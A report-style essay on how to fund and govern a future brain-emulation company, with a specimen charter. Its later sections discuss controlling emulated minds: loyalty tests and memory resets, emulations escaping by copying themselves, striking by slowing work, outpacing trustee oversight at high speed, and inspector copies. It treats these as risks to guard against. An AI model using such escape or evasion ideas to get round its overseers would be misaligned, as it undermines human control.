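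Because a data centre cannot move, founders can in practice choose their country only once. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not have taken the same form in Europe. European law would probably also rule out a golden share as vague as US Steel's. But the Nexperia case shows that a European minister can still take charge of a company overnight, so Europe protects companies better against some methods of government control than others. Spreading the company over several countries is less safe than it looks. Nexperia depended on factories in both Europe and China, and a government in either place could halt much of its business.

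A law overrides any charter. The state that enforces the charter can also rewrite its company law, pass an emergency act in a day or forbid the directors to tell anyone what it has ordered. Courts can undo some of this, but slowly. Lin's first order protecting Anthropic came 27 days after the ban, which was quick for a court. In that time, officials who had taken over a data centre could have copied every scan in it.

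## Can an emulation project raise billions without selling control?

A charter that denies control to investors, executives and ministers must still let the project pay its bills. Donors could probably pay for emulating a fly and perhaps a mouse. A human emulation would cost so much more that the project would need governments, investors or suppliers, and each would ask for something in return.

### What each stage would cost

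Emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Much of that would pay for recording and scanning many animals, because nobody yet knows how much data a good model needs. One project to record and then scan the same zebrafish has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

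Cost estimates for mapping a mouse brain have fallen sharply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the money and time needed to map the wiring of a mouse's 70 million neurons. According to Schons, it estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and that proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing of each neuron, would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years.

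Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough, though the same essay also puts the cost of the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. Three advances explain the change. Google's tracing software, PATHFINDER, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, so ordinary light microscopes can pick out its connections. E11 Bio's labels give each neuron its own colour code.

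An 80-fold saving would cut Wellcome's proofreading bill to between $90 million and $260 million. But Schons also puts the current price of proofreading one rodent neuron at about $1,000, or $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. An 80-fold saving on that would leave a bill of nearly $900 million. The $100 million estimate therefore depends on software doing almost all the proofreading. Many experts expect this soon, but nobody has yet proofread a whole mammal's brain this way.

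Schons guesses that if the work on smaller animals succeeds, the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain, as opposed to a map of one, would cost about $1 billion in the 2030s and could easily cost ten times as much.

Multiplying the cost of the mouse map by a thousand gives about $100 billion for the first map of a human brain, assuming today's prices for microscopes and storage. Schons expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s or 20 to 50 years after that, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The two figures are compatible only if prices fall a long way. Schons also expects the first human model to combine data from many people, so a project could spend all that money before it could copy any particular engineer.

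### Where donations run out

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, about $100 million would pay for an insect emulation or a first mouse map, which one very rich donor could afford. For a $1 billion budget, they suggest a group of large philanthropists or a new government programme. Above $10 billion, they propose only a coalition of governments, philanthropists and industry on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They estimate that the world has spent about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past two decades, so a $50 billion emulation would cost as much as a century of that spending.

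New fortunes from AI may raise the limit. At the listing price of $83, the shares in Anthropic's public benefit fund were worth about $70 billion. The founders' pledges come to more than $110 billion, based on the shareholdings that Lichtenberg reports. None of this money is promised to brain emulation, and nobody could sell so many shares at once without pushing down the price. A donor who paid for the whole project could also control it without any votes, by threatening to stop funding it.

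### Terms for donors, agencies and investors

A project is safer with several smaller donors than with one, and safer still if they pay in advance rather than yearly. The focused research organisation, the form E11 Bio takes, suits this kind of funding. It is a nonprofit start-up that pursues one technical goal for a fixed period, often about five years. The form is weakest at the end of that period, when somebody has to decide who gets the data and equipment. Publishing everything is a sensible default for a map of a mouse brain but would be disastrous for a scan of a living person's mind.

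Public agencies seldom ask for shares. They influence a project through the research plan, the reporting rules and the decision whether to renew its grant. One such agency, the US National Institutes of Health, launched a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

Investors will sometimes pay billions for shares that give them little or no control. Zinner reports that when Anthropic went public, seven chip and computing companies bought $26 billion of its non-voting Class N stock. The public paid about $81 billion for Class A shares, although Anthropic warned in its prospectus that their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

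However, Anthropic already had billions of dollars in revenue and could choose among eager investors. An emulation project without revenue would have much less bargaining power, as MPower did with its lenders.

Copying Anthropic's non-voting shares could also end the purpose trust's control of the emulation company. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Class N shares generally turn into voting Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. This does little harm at Anthropic, where Class A can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote. But if the emulation company's 98 million Class B shares converted in the same way, the buyers would outvote the trust once investors had sold slightly more than two million of them, about 2% of the company. The company's non-voting shares should therefore stay non-voting whoever owns them.

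### Why OpenAI dropped its cap on returns

A project can also limit how much its investors earn. OpenAI (2019) capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times what they put in, and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and OpenAI's charity would own everything beyond that. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the charity's mission.

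A cap on returns leaves investors with all their votes, but it weakens their motive to push for growth once they are close to the limit. If the cap is 100 times the investment, even an investor whose stake had grown fiftyfold would gain from doubling it.

OpenAI gave two reasons for abandoning the cap. In December 2024 it wrote that investors putting in so much capital "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It had already promised investors in a $6.6 billion funding round that it would remove the cap within two years, according to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*. Sam Altman later argued, in a letter to staff published by OpenAI (2025), that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

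Both reasons involve competition for money, since an investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival has little reason to accept a cap. An emulation project might have few scientific rivals, but it would still compete with AI companies for investors. It could probably cap returns for early supporters who care about its purpose, but it should not count on doing so in a round of several billion dollars.

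### Suppliers who own shares

Computing companies may offer an emulation project money when ordinary investors will not, because the project would spend much of it renting their computers. For example, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue comes from sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three companies also sell AI that competes with Anthropic's, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own computing needs first.

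Their loans and funding agreements can matter more than their shares. Rijo reports that Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. A debt on those terms doubles in just under eight years. Anthropic may earn enough to repay it, but an emulation company could still be scanning tissue when its debt doubled. Its lenders could then demand votes in exchange for more time.

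Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A similar target at an emulation company would push the directors to rent out copies of an engineer sooner and to more customers, without any shareholder vote. The founders should refuse funding linked to revenue and avoid having the same company as landlord, lender and main customer.

### Raising $5 billion in three rounds

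Suppose the emulation company is initially worth $1 billion, with 100 million shares held by its founders, staff and purpose trust. It raises $5 billion in three rounds. Its research goes well, so it is worth $3 billion before the second round and $6 billion before the third. In each round, new investors put in half of the company's value before the round and receive a third of the shares outstanding afterward.

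Ordinary shares carry one vote each. In the alternative structure, the trust's two million Class A shares carry all the votes, and everyone else holds non-voting Class B shares.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | – | $0.5bn | $1.5bn | $3bn |
| Company's value afterwards | $1bn | $1.5bn | $4.5bn | $9bn |
| New investors' economic rights, either way | 0% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 70.4% |
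| New investors' votes, ordinary shares | 0% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 70.4% |
| New investors' votes, non-voting shares | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trust's votes, non-voting shares | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust's economic rights, either way | 2% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

If the company sells ordinary shares, investors gain a majority in the second round. By then it has raised $2 billion, which might pay for a mouse emulation but is far less than a human one would cost. The people who set the project's purpose would lose control long before the human emulation they were worried about existed.

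Selling non-voting shares keeps the trust in control but dilutes its economic stake below the 2% it needs to sue to enforce the company's public benefit duties. Donors could prevent this by giving the trust $100 million to buy 2% of the new shares in every round.

Investors might also pay less for shares without votes. If they insisted on a 10% discount each time, they would end up with 73.4% of the company instead of 70.4%. The difference would cost the original owners about $275 million, a modest price for keeping control of a $9 billion company.

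The example assumes steady success, which is when founders need protection least. If the scanning went badly and the company was worth only $1.5 billion before the third round, $3 billion would buy two-thirds of it, and the investors could probably insist on votes. The trust could refuse, but if the company could not pay next month's salaries, refusing might force it to close. The charter should require the directors to start raising money while they still have enough cash for two years, and to shrink or pause the project before they offer anyone votes.

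### DeepMind asks after the sale

Founders can usually get better terms before they take the money. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on the talks. DeepMind's proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

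Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis was no longer its chief executive. Google said he was taking on a wider role in science and long-term strategy. Three DeepMind engineers told the magazine that power was moving from London to California, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

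None of this shows that Google turned DeepMind against its purpose, and Google's money paid for research that an independent laboratory might not have afforded. But Alphabet already owned DeepMind and paid its bills, so DeepMind had little to offer in return for independence. Setting limits early isn't enough on its own, since OpenAI capped its investors' returns from the first round and still traded the cap away. An emulation company should settle who holds the votes before its first investor signs, and should need an outside enforcer's consent to change this later.

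### The Human Brain Project changes its leaders

Public money can change who runs a project even when there are no shares to buy. In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as a ten-year research programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led it from Lausanne, had promised a computer simulation of the human brain. In July 2014, soon after the project dropped research on cognition from its core plan, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that called it too narrow and its management opaque, and threatened a boycott.

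A mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, who ran a large German research centre, examined the complaints. Its 2015 report supported many of them and objected that Markram held roles both in the bodies that ran the project and in those that supervised it. The project's board dissolved the three-person executive committee he sat on, and a broader group took over. The project then concentrated more on shared databases and computing tools, and it ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain.

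The critics had no votes, but the Commission paid in stages and wanted other neuroscientists to take part. Outsiders changed the leadership in less than a year, which outsiders could not do to the OpenAI Foundation's directors. The same pressure also helped change the project's goal. That may have been wise, since many neuroscientists thought the original goal was premature, but a funder with worse motives could use its grants the same way. An emulation project should accept grant terms that let an agency demand new managers after misconduct, and refuse terms that let it rewrite the duties protecting the people scanned.

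### Bostrom's case for open investment

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote an influential 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, would rely less on special structures. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies building advanced AI sell shares to people and governments worldwide. Ordinary company law would govern the owners, the companies would have stronger internal oversight than usual, and regulators would set the safety rules. The host government would promise not to seize the company. Bostrom writes about AI, but his argument applies to any project that might give its owner extraordinary power.

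His best argument is that courts and governments have long protected shareholders, so those protections may survive pressure better than "some novel ad hoc governance scheme". OpenAI's record supports him, because its unusual structure didn't stop a dismissed chief executive from regaining his job within a week, and it later lost its cap on investors' returns. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to oppose a seizure of the project. A foreign government that might otherwise start a rival project, or sabotage this one, could buy shares instead.

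Bostrom adds that open investment would be fairer than a national project. If Americans alone owned the project in equal parts, 95.8% of humanity would own nothing. He calculates a Gini coefficient of about 0.96 for that arrangement, where 1 means one person owns everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's existing share ownership.

These figures compare open investment with nationalisation, not with a company under a purpose trust, and they measure share ownership better than control. When millions of people own small stakes, few have a reason to supervise the managers, so an executive may find it easier to capture the company. Bostrom notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. He compares them to elected representatives, but savers do not choose an index fund for its manager's views on brain emulation. Small shareholders are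 also prone to amoral drift, since most would sell to a high bidder.

The legal protections Bostrom praises were built to protect owners, and they would work just as well for an owner who had bought the company to misuse it. Bostrom relies on regulators to stop that, but an emulation company also has to guard against its own government. He answers that the company and the state could each block the other. This would help against a minister who wanted copies of an engineer for the army if the directors were willing to refuse, but not if the ministry was the company's best customer.

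His argument from urgency is also weaker for brain emulation. Advanced AI may arrive within years, which would leave little time to test new institutions, but human emulation is probably decades away. The founders could try out a trust and its enforcer while the company was still working on fly brains, and correct mistakes before they mattered.

The two approaches can be partly combined. Bostrom's model allows share classes with different voting rights, and he hopes that charities will hold a large stake. An emulation company could leave the votes with a trust and sell non-voting shares worldwide, which would give many people a reason to defend it. This would satisfy investors and governments that mainly wanted a share of the profits, but not a rival government that wanted a say in how the emulations were used. Bostrom is right that such a government might then build its own emulations.

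## What changes when the company can run human minds?

OpenAI, Novo Nordisk and US Steel employ people who can resign and work no faster than the directors supervising them. Emulated employees might be unable to leave and think a hundred times faster. They might also be persons, in which case nobody should own them. Nobody has run a human emulation, so claims about how one would work are predictions. The law on companies, trusts and software already exists, but no court has applied it to an emulated mind.

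### Staff who cannot resign

OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 because almost all the staff could credibly threaten to leave. Emulated engineers could not carry out such a threat, because they would exist only on computers that their company controlled.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an employer might use emulated workers. The employer would save each emulation's state regularly and choose the state in which it worked best, rested and free of distractions. For each short task, the employer would start a copy from that state and delete it when the task was done. Shulman suggests that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The employer could also stage situations to test copies' loyalty, keep a saved state whose copies passed, and replace each copy made from it before experience changed that copy's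 views.

Shulman focuses on "superorganisms", groups of copies that accept deletion for the sake of the group. Some people might accept deletion. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Copies who cared about their own survival "would prefer to escape", but a company that controlled the hardware they ran on could try to stop them.

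In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagines freer workers, who decide for themselves whether to make copies and who borrow money to pay for the hardware. A contract lawyer who would accept a low wage might keep copying herself until wages fell to that level, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could then be copies of her. Such workers could quit, but this would achieve little because an identical colleague would do the job for the same pay.

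Human staff would keep some power at first, because copies would be expensive. Suppose 150 of the emulation company's 200 employees resign when the board rents copies of an engineer to an army. If each copy costs $40,000 an hour to run, replacing them with copies would cost $6 million an hour. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, this would fall to $6,000 an hour, or $40 per copy, and the board could ignore the resignations.

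A captive workforce of copied engineers could help a good board. OpenAI's directors might have been able to keep Sam Altman out if copied engineers could have kept the company running. But a captured board would gain just as much, and so would a dismissed chief executive who kept the operating passwords and refused to leave. The charter specifies who should hold the passwords, but whoever actually holds them needs much less cooperation from others when the workforce is captive.

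Copies might still resist by working slowly or badly. Because they think alike, an order that outraged one would probably outrage them all, so their strike could be more complete than a human one. The company could end it by restoring the copies from a state saved before they heard the order, which would also erase their memory of anything they had witnessed since.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) tells the story of Emma, an emulation whose developer routinely erases her memory. The developer stages false escapes to see what she will do, and gives her copies fake chances to report one another's misconduct. An emulation with that history could not tell whether a hotline to a trust's enforcer was real. Emma's developer is a nonprofit, yet it prepares special editions of her for armies and totalitarian governments.

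This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but it shows why an enforcer should not wait for emulations to complain. Hanson notes that someone could torture an upload without leaving physical evidence, so the enforcer would need to inspect the logs and saved states directly.

### Meetings at a hundred times human speed

Safeguards that depend on the calendar become weaker if emulations run faster than people. At 100 times human speed, 700 days pass for an emulation between weekly trustee meetings. Hanson's essay gives an example of uploads that run about 260 times faster than people.

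| Safeguard | Real time | At 100 times human speed | At 260 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of an emergency trustee meeting | 48 hours | 6.6 months | 1.4 years |
| Gap between weekly trustee meetings | 7 days | 1.9 years | 5 years |
| Notice to California's attorney general under OpenAI's memorandum | 21 days | 5.7 years | 15 years |
| Wait for the first court order protecting Anthropic | 27 days | 7.4 years | 19 years |
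| A 90-day notice period | 90 days | 25 years | 64 years |

A single fast emulation could plan, fail and start again many times before the trustees next met. A thousand copies at ordinary speed would also do a lot of work in a week, but each would have only that week to learn from its mistakes.

Existing systems are much slower than this. The Fudan simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so it took a week to simulate 84 minutes. It would have to run 12,000 times faster to reach 100 times human speed. Hanson expected early uploads to gain little from extra speed, because their co-workers and most physical machinery would still move at a human pace.

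The speed of emulations would not weaken every safeguard. Selling the company would still take weeks, because a buyer has to sign and shareholders have to vote, so a trust's veto over new voting shares would work about as well as it does now. Periodic review would fail against work that emulations could do entirely on the company's machines, such as looking for a way around the access controls or planning a political campaign. An enforcer who read the logs every quarter might find 25 years of such work from each copy.

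The company would normally carry on until the trustees objected, but an automatic hold would stop the machines unless the trustees had approved more running time. Suppose the trustees allow one customer 100 years of emulated work in total. Fifty copies running at 100 times human speed would use that up in just over a week, and the software would then pause them until the trustees had examined the results. Someone outside the company should keep one of the keys needed to restart them, because an engineer who maintained the hold could otherwise disable it.

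A hold can enforce a limit, but it can't be used to separate harmful work from harmless work. Fifty copies planning a coup would use up the allowance as fast as fifty copies writing tax software. An emulation running at that speed experiences a month in about seven hours, so the trustees would have to meet that often to review each month of its experience.

Enforcers could use fast inspectors instead. Shulman suggests that two hostile countries could monitor each other with joint teams of emulations, with each side contributing copies it trusted. The teams would run in software that both sides could check, send only short public messages, and be regularly reset to a saved state so that they could not carry secrets home. An enforcer could similarly use copies of a trusted inspector if they ran on machines the company could not pause.

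The charter could more simply forbid running emulations faster than human speed unless the trustees and the enforcer both agreed. The company might lose business to a rival that had no such limit, but the people supervising the company could keep up with each emulation.

### Emulated founders, directors and trustees

Delaware requires every corporate director to be a natural person, which normally means a human being, so an emulated founder probably could not take a board seat there today. BeInCrypto reports that Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would stop AI from acting as "any officer, director, or manager". The bill defines AI as software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which appears broad enough to include an emulation. A Missouri bill would also keep AI out of corporate roles, according to Fox News.

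Delaware may move in the other direction. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company that an AI agent would manage from day to day. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. The company would have a single owner, who must keep it adequately funded, and officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. The trial would end after 30 months. On 19 November the plan was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the legislature (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). It is unclear whether an emulation would count as an AI agent.

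Even if the law banned emulated directors, a human director could still vote as an emulated founder advised. Founders should therefore plan for emulated officers whether or not the law allows emulations to hold board seats.

Death and retirement eventually remove every human officer. Anthropic's founders, for example, lose their special share once too few of them remain in their joint company. If a similar rule counted emulated founders, the share might never lapse, because, as Hanson points out, saved backups could make them nearly immortal. A term limit would help, but a trustee running at 100 times human speed would experience a five-year term as 500 years. Hanson speculates that uploads might go mad or become less able to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, while Bradley and Saad's Emma declines after a hundred. Nobody knows which guess is closer, so a charter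 should limit a trustee's term in both calendar time and experienced time.

If a trustee can be copied, the trust deed should specify which copy holds her seat on the board. Suppose the company scans a trustee and runs three copies of her. Each remembers accepting the appointment, and the deed names only her. If all three could vote on a board of five, she would have a majority. If only one could vote, the chief executive might pause that copy when she became suspicious and run one saved a month earlier, before her suspicions began. The deed should give the seat to one registered copy and declare it vacant if anyone pauses, restores or replaces that copy without the enforcer's consent. It should also bar other copies of a sitting trustee from the board, since they would hardly be independent of her.

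A trustee might also have a personal stake in how the company treats its emulations. Anthropic tries to keep its trustees free of any financial interest in the company, but Alcor, an Arizona cryonics charity, chooses trustees with a personal interest. Alcor stores people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Under the trust agreement that Alcor (1997) adopted for their care, all five trustees must have arranged their own preservation, and at least three must be relatives or close companions of someone already in storage. The trustees receive no salary and cannot work for Alcor.

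Trustees with relatives in cryonic storage have a strong reason to keep the tanks cold. An emulation trust could similarly appoint the widow of a man the company had scanned, who would care how it treated his emulation. But a chief executive could reward her by running him for longer, or threaten to pause him. An emulated trustee would be even more vulnerable, because the executive could pause the trustee herself. An independent host should therefore run any emulation who serves as a trustee or is close to one.

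### Can a trust own a person?

Software is not a person under current American law, and several states have passed laws to keep it that way. Idaho passed the first law against AI personhood in 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. North Dakota and Utah followed, and Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). The original text of the Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) excludes "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine" from the legal meaning of "person". Under that wording, an emulation would not be a legal person even if it had all of a human being's memories.

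*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) criticizes these laws mainly for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing the science. Their supporters often have the practical aim of stopping companies from blaming software for accidents. Legislators may change their minds before anyone emulates a human, which would cause problems for a trust that relied on owning emulations. The founders might also agree with Bradley and Saad that it is wrong to treat a conscious emulation in ways that would be grossly wrong for a human. A trust could avoid some of these difficulties by owning shares and equipment and treating emulations as people in its care.

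A purpose trust that owns the company can forbid it to run anyone without consent, but only the trust's enforcer can sue over a breach. If the trust instead names the emulations as beneficiaries, each could in principle sue for itself, once a court accepted that an emulation could be a beneficiary.

Making the emulations beneficiaries would also create a danger. The beneficiaries of an ordinary English trust can end it if they all agree. A chief executive who controlled the machines could therefore start ten thousand copies of one loyal engineer, delete everyone who objected and show the court that all the beneficiaries consented. A trust with both a purpose and beneficiaries would be safer. It would vote according to its purpose, and the emulations would have a right to decent treatment and to private contact with the enforcer, but no power to end the trust. The Cayman Islands' STAR trusts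 already allow this.

### Three existing substitutes for personhood

Alcor spent almost eight years writing a trust for its patients. Because they "have no legal existence", as Alcor puts it, it named itself as the beneficiary on their behalf. If the law later classifies them as alive, Alcor will continue to represent them until they are conscious and can act for themselves. The trust has been irrevocable since 1999. Amendments need a unanimous vote of both the trustees and Alcor's directors, and neither group can change the trust's ultimate purpose.

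An emulation trust could copy those rules, but it should not copy the choice of beneficiary. Alcor's directors elect the trustees, and Alcor makes all decisions about the patients' care and location. The trust protects the money from Alcor's creditors and stops Alcor from spending it on other things. But because Alcor is the beneficiary, it would hold the beneficiary's right to complain if it mistreated a patient.

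Emulations would also cost far more to support. A sister trust that holds Alcor's patient care investments had about $16.4 million at the end of 2022. At $40,000 an hour, that would pay to run one emulation for 17 days. An endowment of that size might pay to store paused emulations safely, but it could not keep them running.

Some people who choose cryonics also set up a revival trust, which holds money for their own future use. The estate lawyers in Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024) disagree about who the beneficiary is. Mark House treats the revived client as a new legal person, partly because people cannot be beneficiaries of their own trusts, and appoints a "trust protector" to decide whether revival has happened. Peggy Hoyt considers the revived client the same person and requires her clients to define revival, which for some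 includes having their brain uploaded to a computer.

Greenleaf Trust's *What's the Purpose of a Revival Trust* concludes that a revival trust is a purpose trust, because no living beneficiary can enforce it. Mother Jones' *These Billionaires Want to Disrupt Death—and Keep Their Fortunes Forever* reports that heirs or a state's attorney general might challenge such a trust, and that courts have yet to test one. A client who accepts uploading as revival should specify which copy inherits. Otherwise, a company could start a second copy and have it claim half the money.

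Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, proposes a way for software to control property without being a person. Someone sets up a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write almost any rules for running it. They write rules that make the software's decisions binding, and then the last member leaves. Under a model law that more than twenty states use, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, but Bayern argues that its rules can remove this limit. New York's statute sets the limit at 180 days and explicitly lets the company choose another period.

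An LLC of this kind could own an emulation's scan and rent the computers that run it, so the emulation would in effect own itself. Tennessee's definition of a person includes companies, so excluding software might not prevent this. Lawyers often tell Bayern that a court would find the result absurd. He replies that it is unclear who could challenge it, and that no sharp line separates a company that follows software from one that follows complicated human procedures. Bayern's reading of the statutes is plausible, but founders should not rely on it until a court has agreed.

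The technique might suit a single emulation that wanted independence, but it would be a dangerous way to own the whole emulation company. The company would have no owner for investors to buy out, but also nobody who could remove a bad manager. Anyone able to edit the software could take control without appearing in the company's documents.

### When a copy leaves the company

A charter binds the company and the people who hold its votes, but not someone who has stolen a working emulation. Hanson warns that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload could secretly make millions more and torture them into slave labour. Shulman expects the incentive to pirate emulations to be stronger than for any present software, because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of businesses' costs. A court could order a known competitor to delete its copy, but would struggle to check that no other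 copies existed, and a foreign government could ignore the order.

The size of the files would give some protection against theft. A one-petabyte model would take about 22 hours to send at 100 gigabits per second, but 93 days at one gigabit per second. The founders could build the data centre with only a slow connection to the outside and ban portable drives. Because a thief can ignore a notice period, these limits would give trustees more time to detect a theft than a notice period would.

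At first, a thief would also need about 20,000 chips to run the copy, which only governments and large companies could easily supply. But the thief could keep the file until running it took fewer chips. If the number required halved every three years, which is only an assumption, about 20 would be enough after thirty years. By then the directors who failed to prevent the theft would probably have retired.

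An emulation might also escape by copying itself elsewhere. Measures that stop thieves would also prevent this, and if emulations are persons, a company that never lets them leave is holding them prisoner. The charter could allow an emulation to move to an independent host that accepts the same limits on copying, and require the company to delete its own copies. Copies could leak from each new host, so the founders would have to accept some risk of theft to let emulations leave.

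If a copy of an emulated engineer leaked, the trust would still control the company's own emulations. But the company would compete with people who ran the same engineer without consent, rest or a speed limit. Its investors would soon ask the trustees to relax the rules.

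## What would a charter against all three kinds of capture contain?

Each ownership form leaves an emulation company open to at least one kind of capture. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases, and careful drafting could improve any of them.

| Form | Against investors | Against executives | Against states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned public benefit corporation | Weak: whoever buys most of the votes elects the board | Moderate: shareholders can replace the directors if enough of them act together | Weak: directors may trade access for permits or contracts |
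| Nonprofit parent | Strong: investors cannot outvote it, though they can withhold money | Weak: its directors often depend on the executives for information | Moderate: an attorney general may defend its purpose or put local jobs first |
| Purpose trust with a controlling share | Strong: the trust can refuse to sell or dilute its votes | Moderate: much depends on who chooses the trustees and pays the enforcer | Moderate: written limits force officials to issue formal orders |
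| Founder control | Strong: the founders outvote everyone else | Weak: the founders are usually the executives | Weak: officials need to persuade only a few people |
| Government golden share | Moderate: ministers can block a buyer if they want to | Moderate: ministers can veto only the decisions on their list | Weak: the share gives the state more power over the company |

There is less evidence for the "strong" ratings of nonprofits and trusts than the long Danish record suggests. Fried and Reiter point out that the owners of Hershey and Novo Nordisk need money for a school and for medical research, so their interests mostly match those of other shareholders. Patagonia has no outside investors. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that took investors' money while self-appointed guardians pursued a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. An emulation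 company would belong with those three, because it would lose money whenever it refused work such as renting a thousand copies of an engineer to an army.

### A specimen charter

No form is strong in every column, so the charter below combines several. It is original to this reference, and no company has adopted it. It applies to the billion-dollar emulation company and covers the company's rules and the deed of the purpose trust, which holds all two million Class A shares. Class B shares, which had no votes in earlier examples, now get two limited voting rights. "Outside holders" are Class B holders who do not work for the company, sell to it or buy from it.

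| Clause | Rule | Reason for the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Class B starts with 98% of the economic rights and the trust with 2%. A $100 million reserve buys the trust 2% of every new share issue. | Delaware requires 2% to sue over the public benefit. The reserve covers $5 billion of fundraising. |
| Board | The trust elects four directors, the founders one, outside holders one and human staff one. Three trustees can appoint or remove a trust director. Four directors can dismiss the chief executive. | Four is a majority of seven, so the trust's directors need no ally. Three is a majority of the trustees. |
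| Trustees | Three outside bodies appoint one trustee each, and the sitting trustees choose two. All must be living humans. Each serves one ten-year term, and one term ends every two years. | Sitting trustees cannot choose a majority. Normal turnover takes at least four years to replace three of the five. |
| Removing a trustee | Three of the other four trustees and one enforcer must agree, or a court must order it. | Three votes avoid a tie, and the enforcer can stop a purge. |
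| Enforcers | Two unconnected institutions can each inspect records and sue alone. They share a $20 million fund. | A captured enforcer cannot silence the other. The fund pays for $2 million of work a year for ten years. |
| Protected changes | Four trustees and both enforcers must approve new voting shares, a sale of Class A, a government veto or board seat, and any change to this charter, by merger or otherwise. | Two trustees or one enforcer can block a change. |
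| Scans | Five directors and four trustees must approve running a new person's emulation, or transferring or licensing a scan. | Three directors or two trustees can block it. |
| Halt | Four directors, three trustees or one enforcer can pause the emulations. An enforcer's halt ends after 30 days unless a court extends it. | Anthropic waited 27 days for its first court order against the government. |
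| Use | Every emulation needs the recorded consent of the person scanned and runs no faster than a human. No customer gets more than 20% of the computing. Work for a customer stops for review after 100 emulated years. | Losing one customer leaves four-fifths of the capacity for others. It would take 400 copies three months to reach the review. |
| Cash and staff | Fundraising starts while two years' cash remains. A deputy, the computing contracts and the dates of staff share sales stay in place if the chief executive goes. | Two years is long enough to hold both override votes. |
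| Override | Outside holders can rewrite or dissolve the trust with two-thirds of their shares before the first human emulation, and 80% afterwards. They must vote twice, a year apart, and one enforcer must agree. Only shares held for two years count in favour. | Two-thirds requires investors from at least two funding rounds. After three rounds, 80% requires investors from all of them. |
| Expiry | The founders' seat passes to the trust after ten years, or at the first human emulation if that comes sooner. Any government share lapses after five years. | Ten years gives the founders time to build the company. Five makes a government justify its share again. |

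One governing body can pause the emulations on its own, but the most dangerous decisions require the approval of two. This is because a mistaken pause costs the company some revenue, while nobody can recall a scan once it has left the building.

The outside appointers could be a national academy of sciences, a bar association and a charity for brain donors' families. If a seat stays empty for 90 days, the other appointers fill it. The company may not suggest candidates. Nobody who worked for the company in the past five years can be a trustee, and trustees must wait five years after leaving the board before they work for the company.

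The charter lets staff elect a director because employees are more likely to accept a dismissal if someone they chose has seen the evidence. Staff could vote using shares like Anthropic's Class E, which carry no claim on profits. The trust can also sue as a shareholder with a 2% stake, and the executor of anyone the company scans can sue under a contract signed before the scan.

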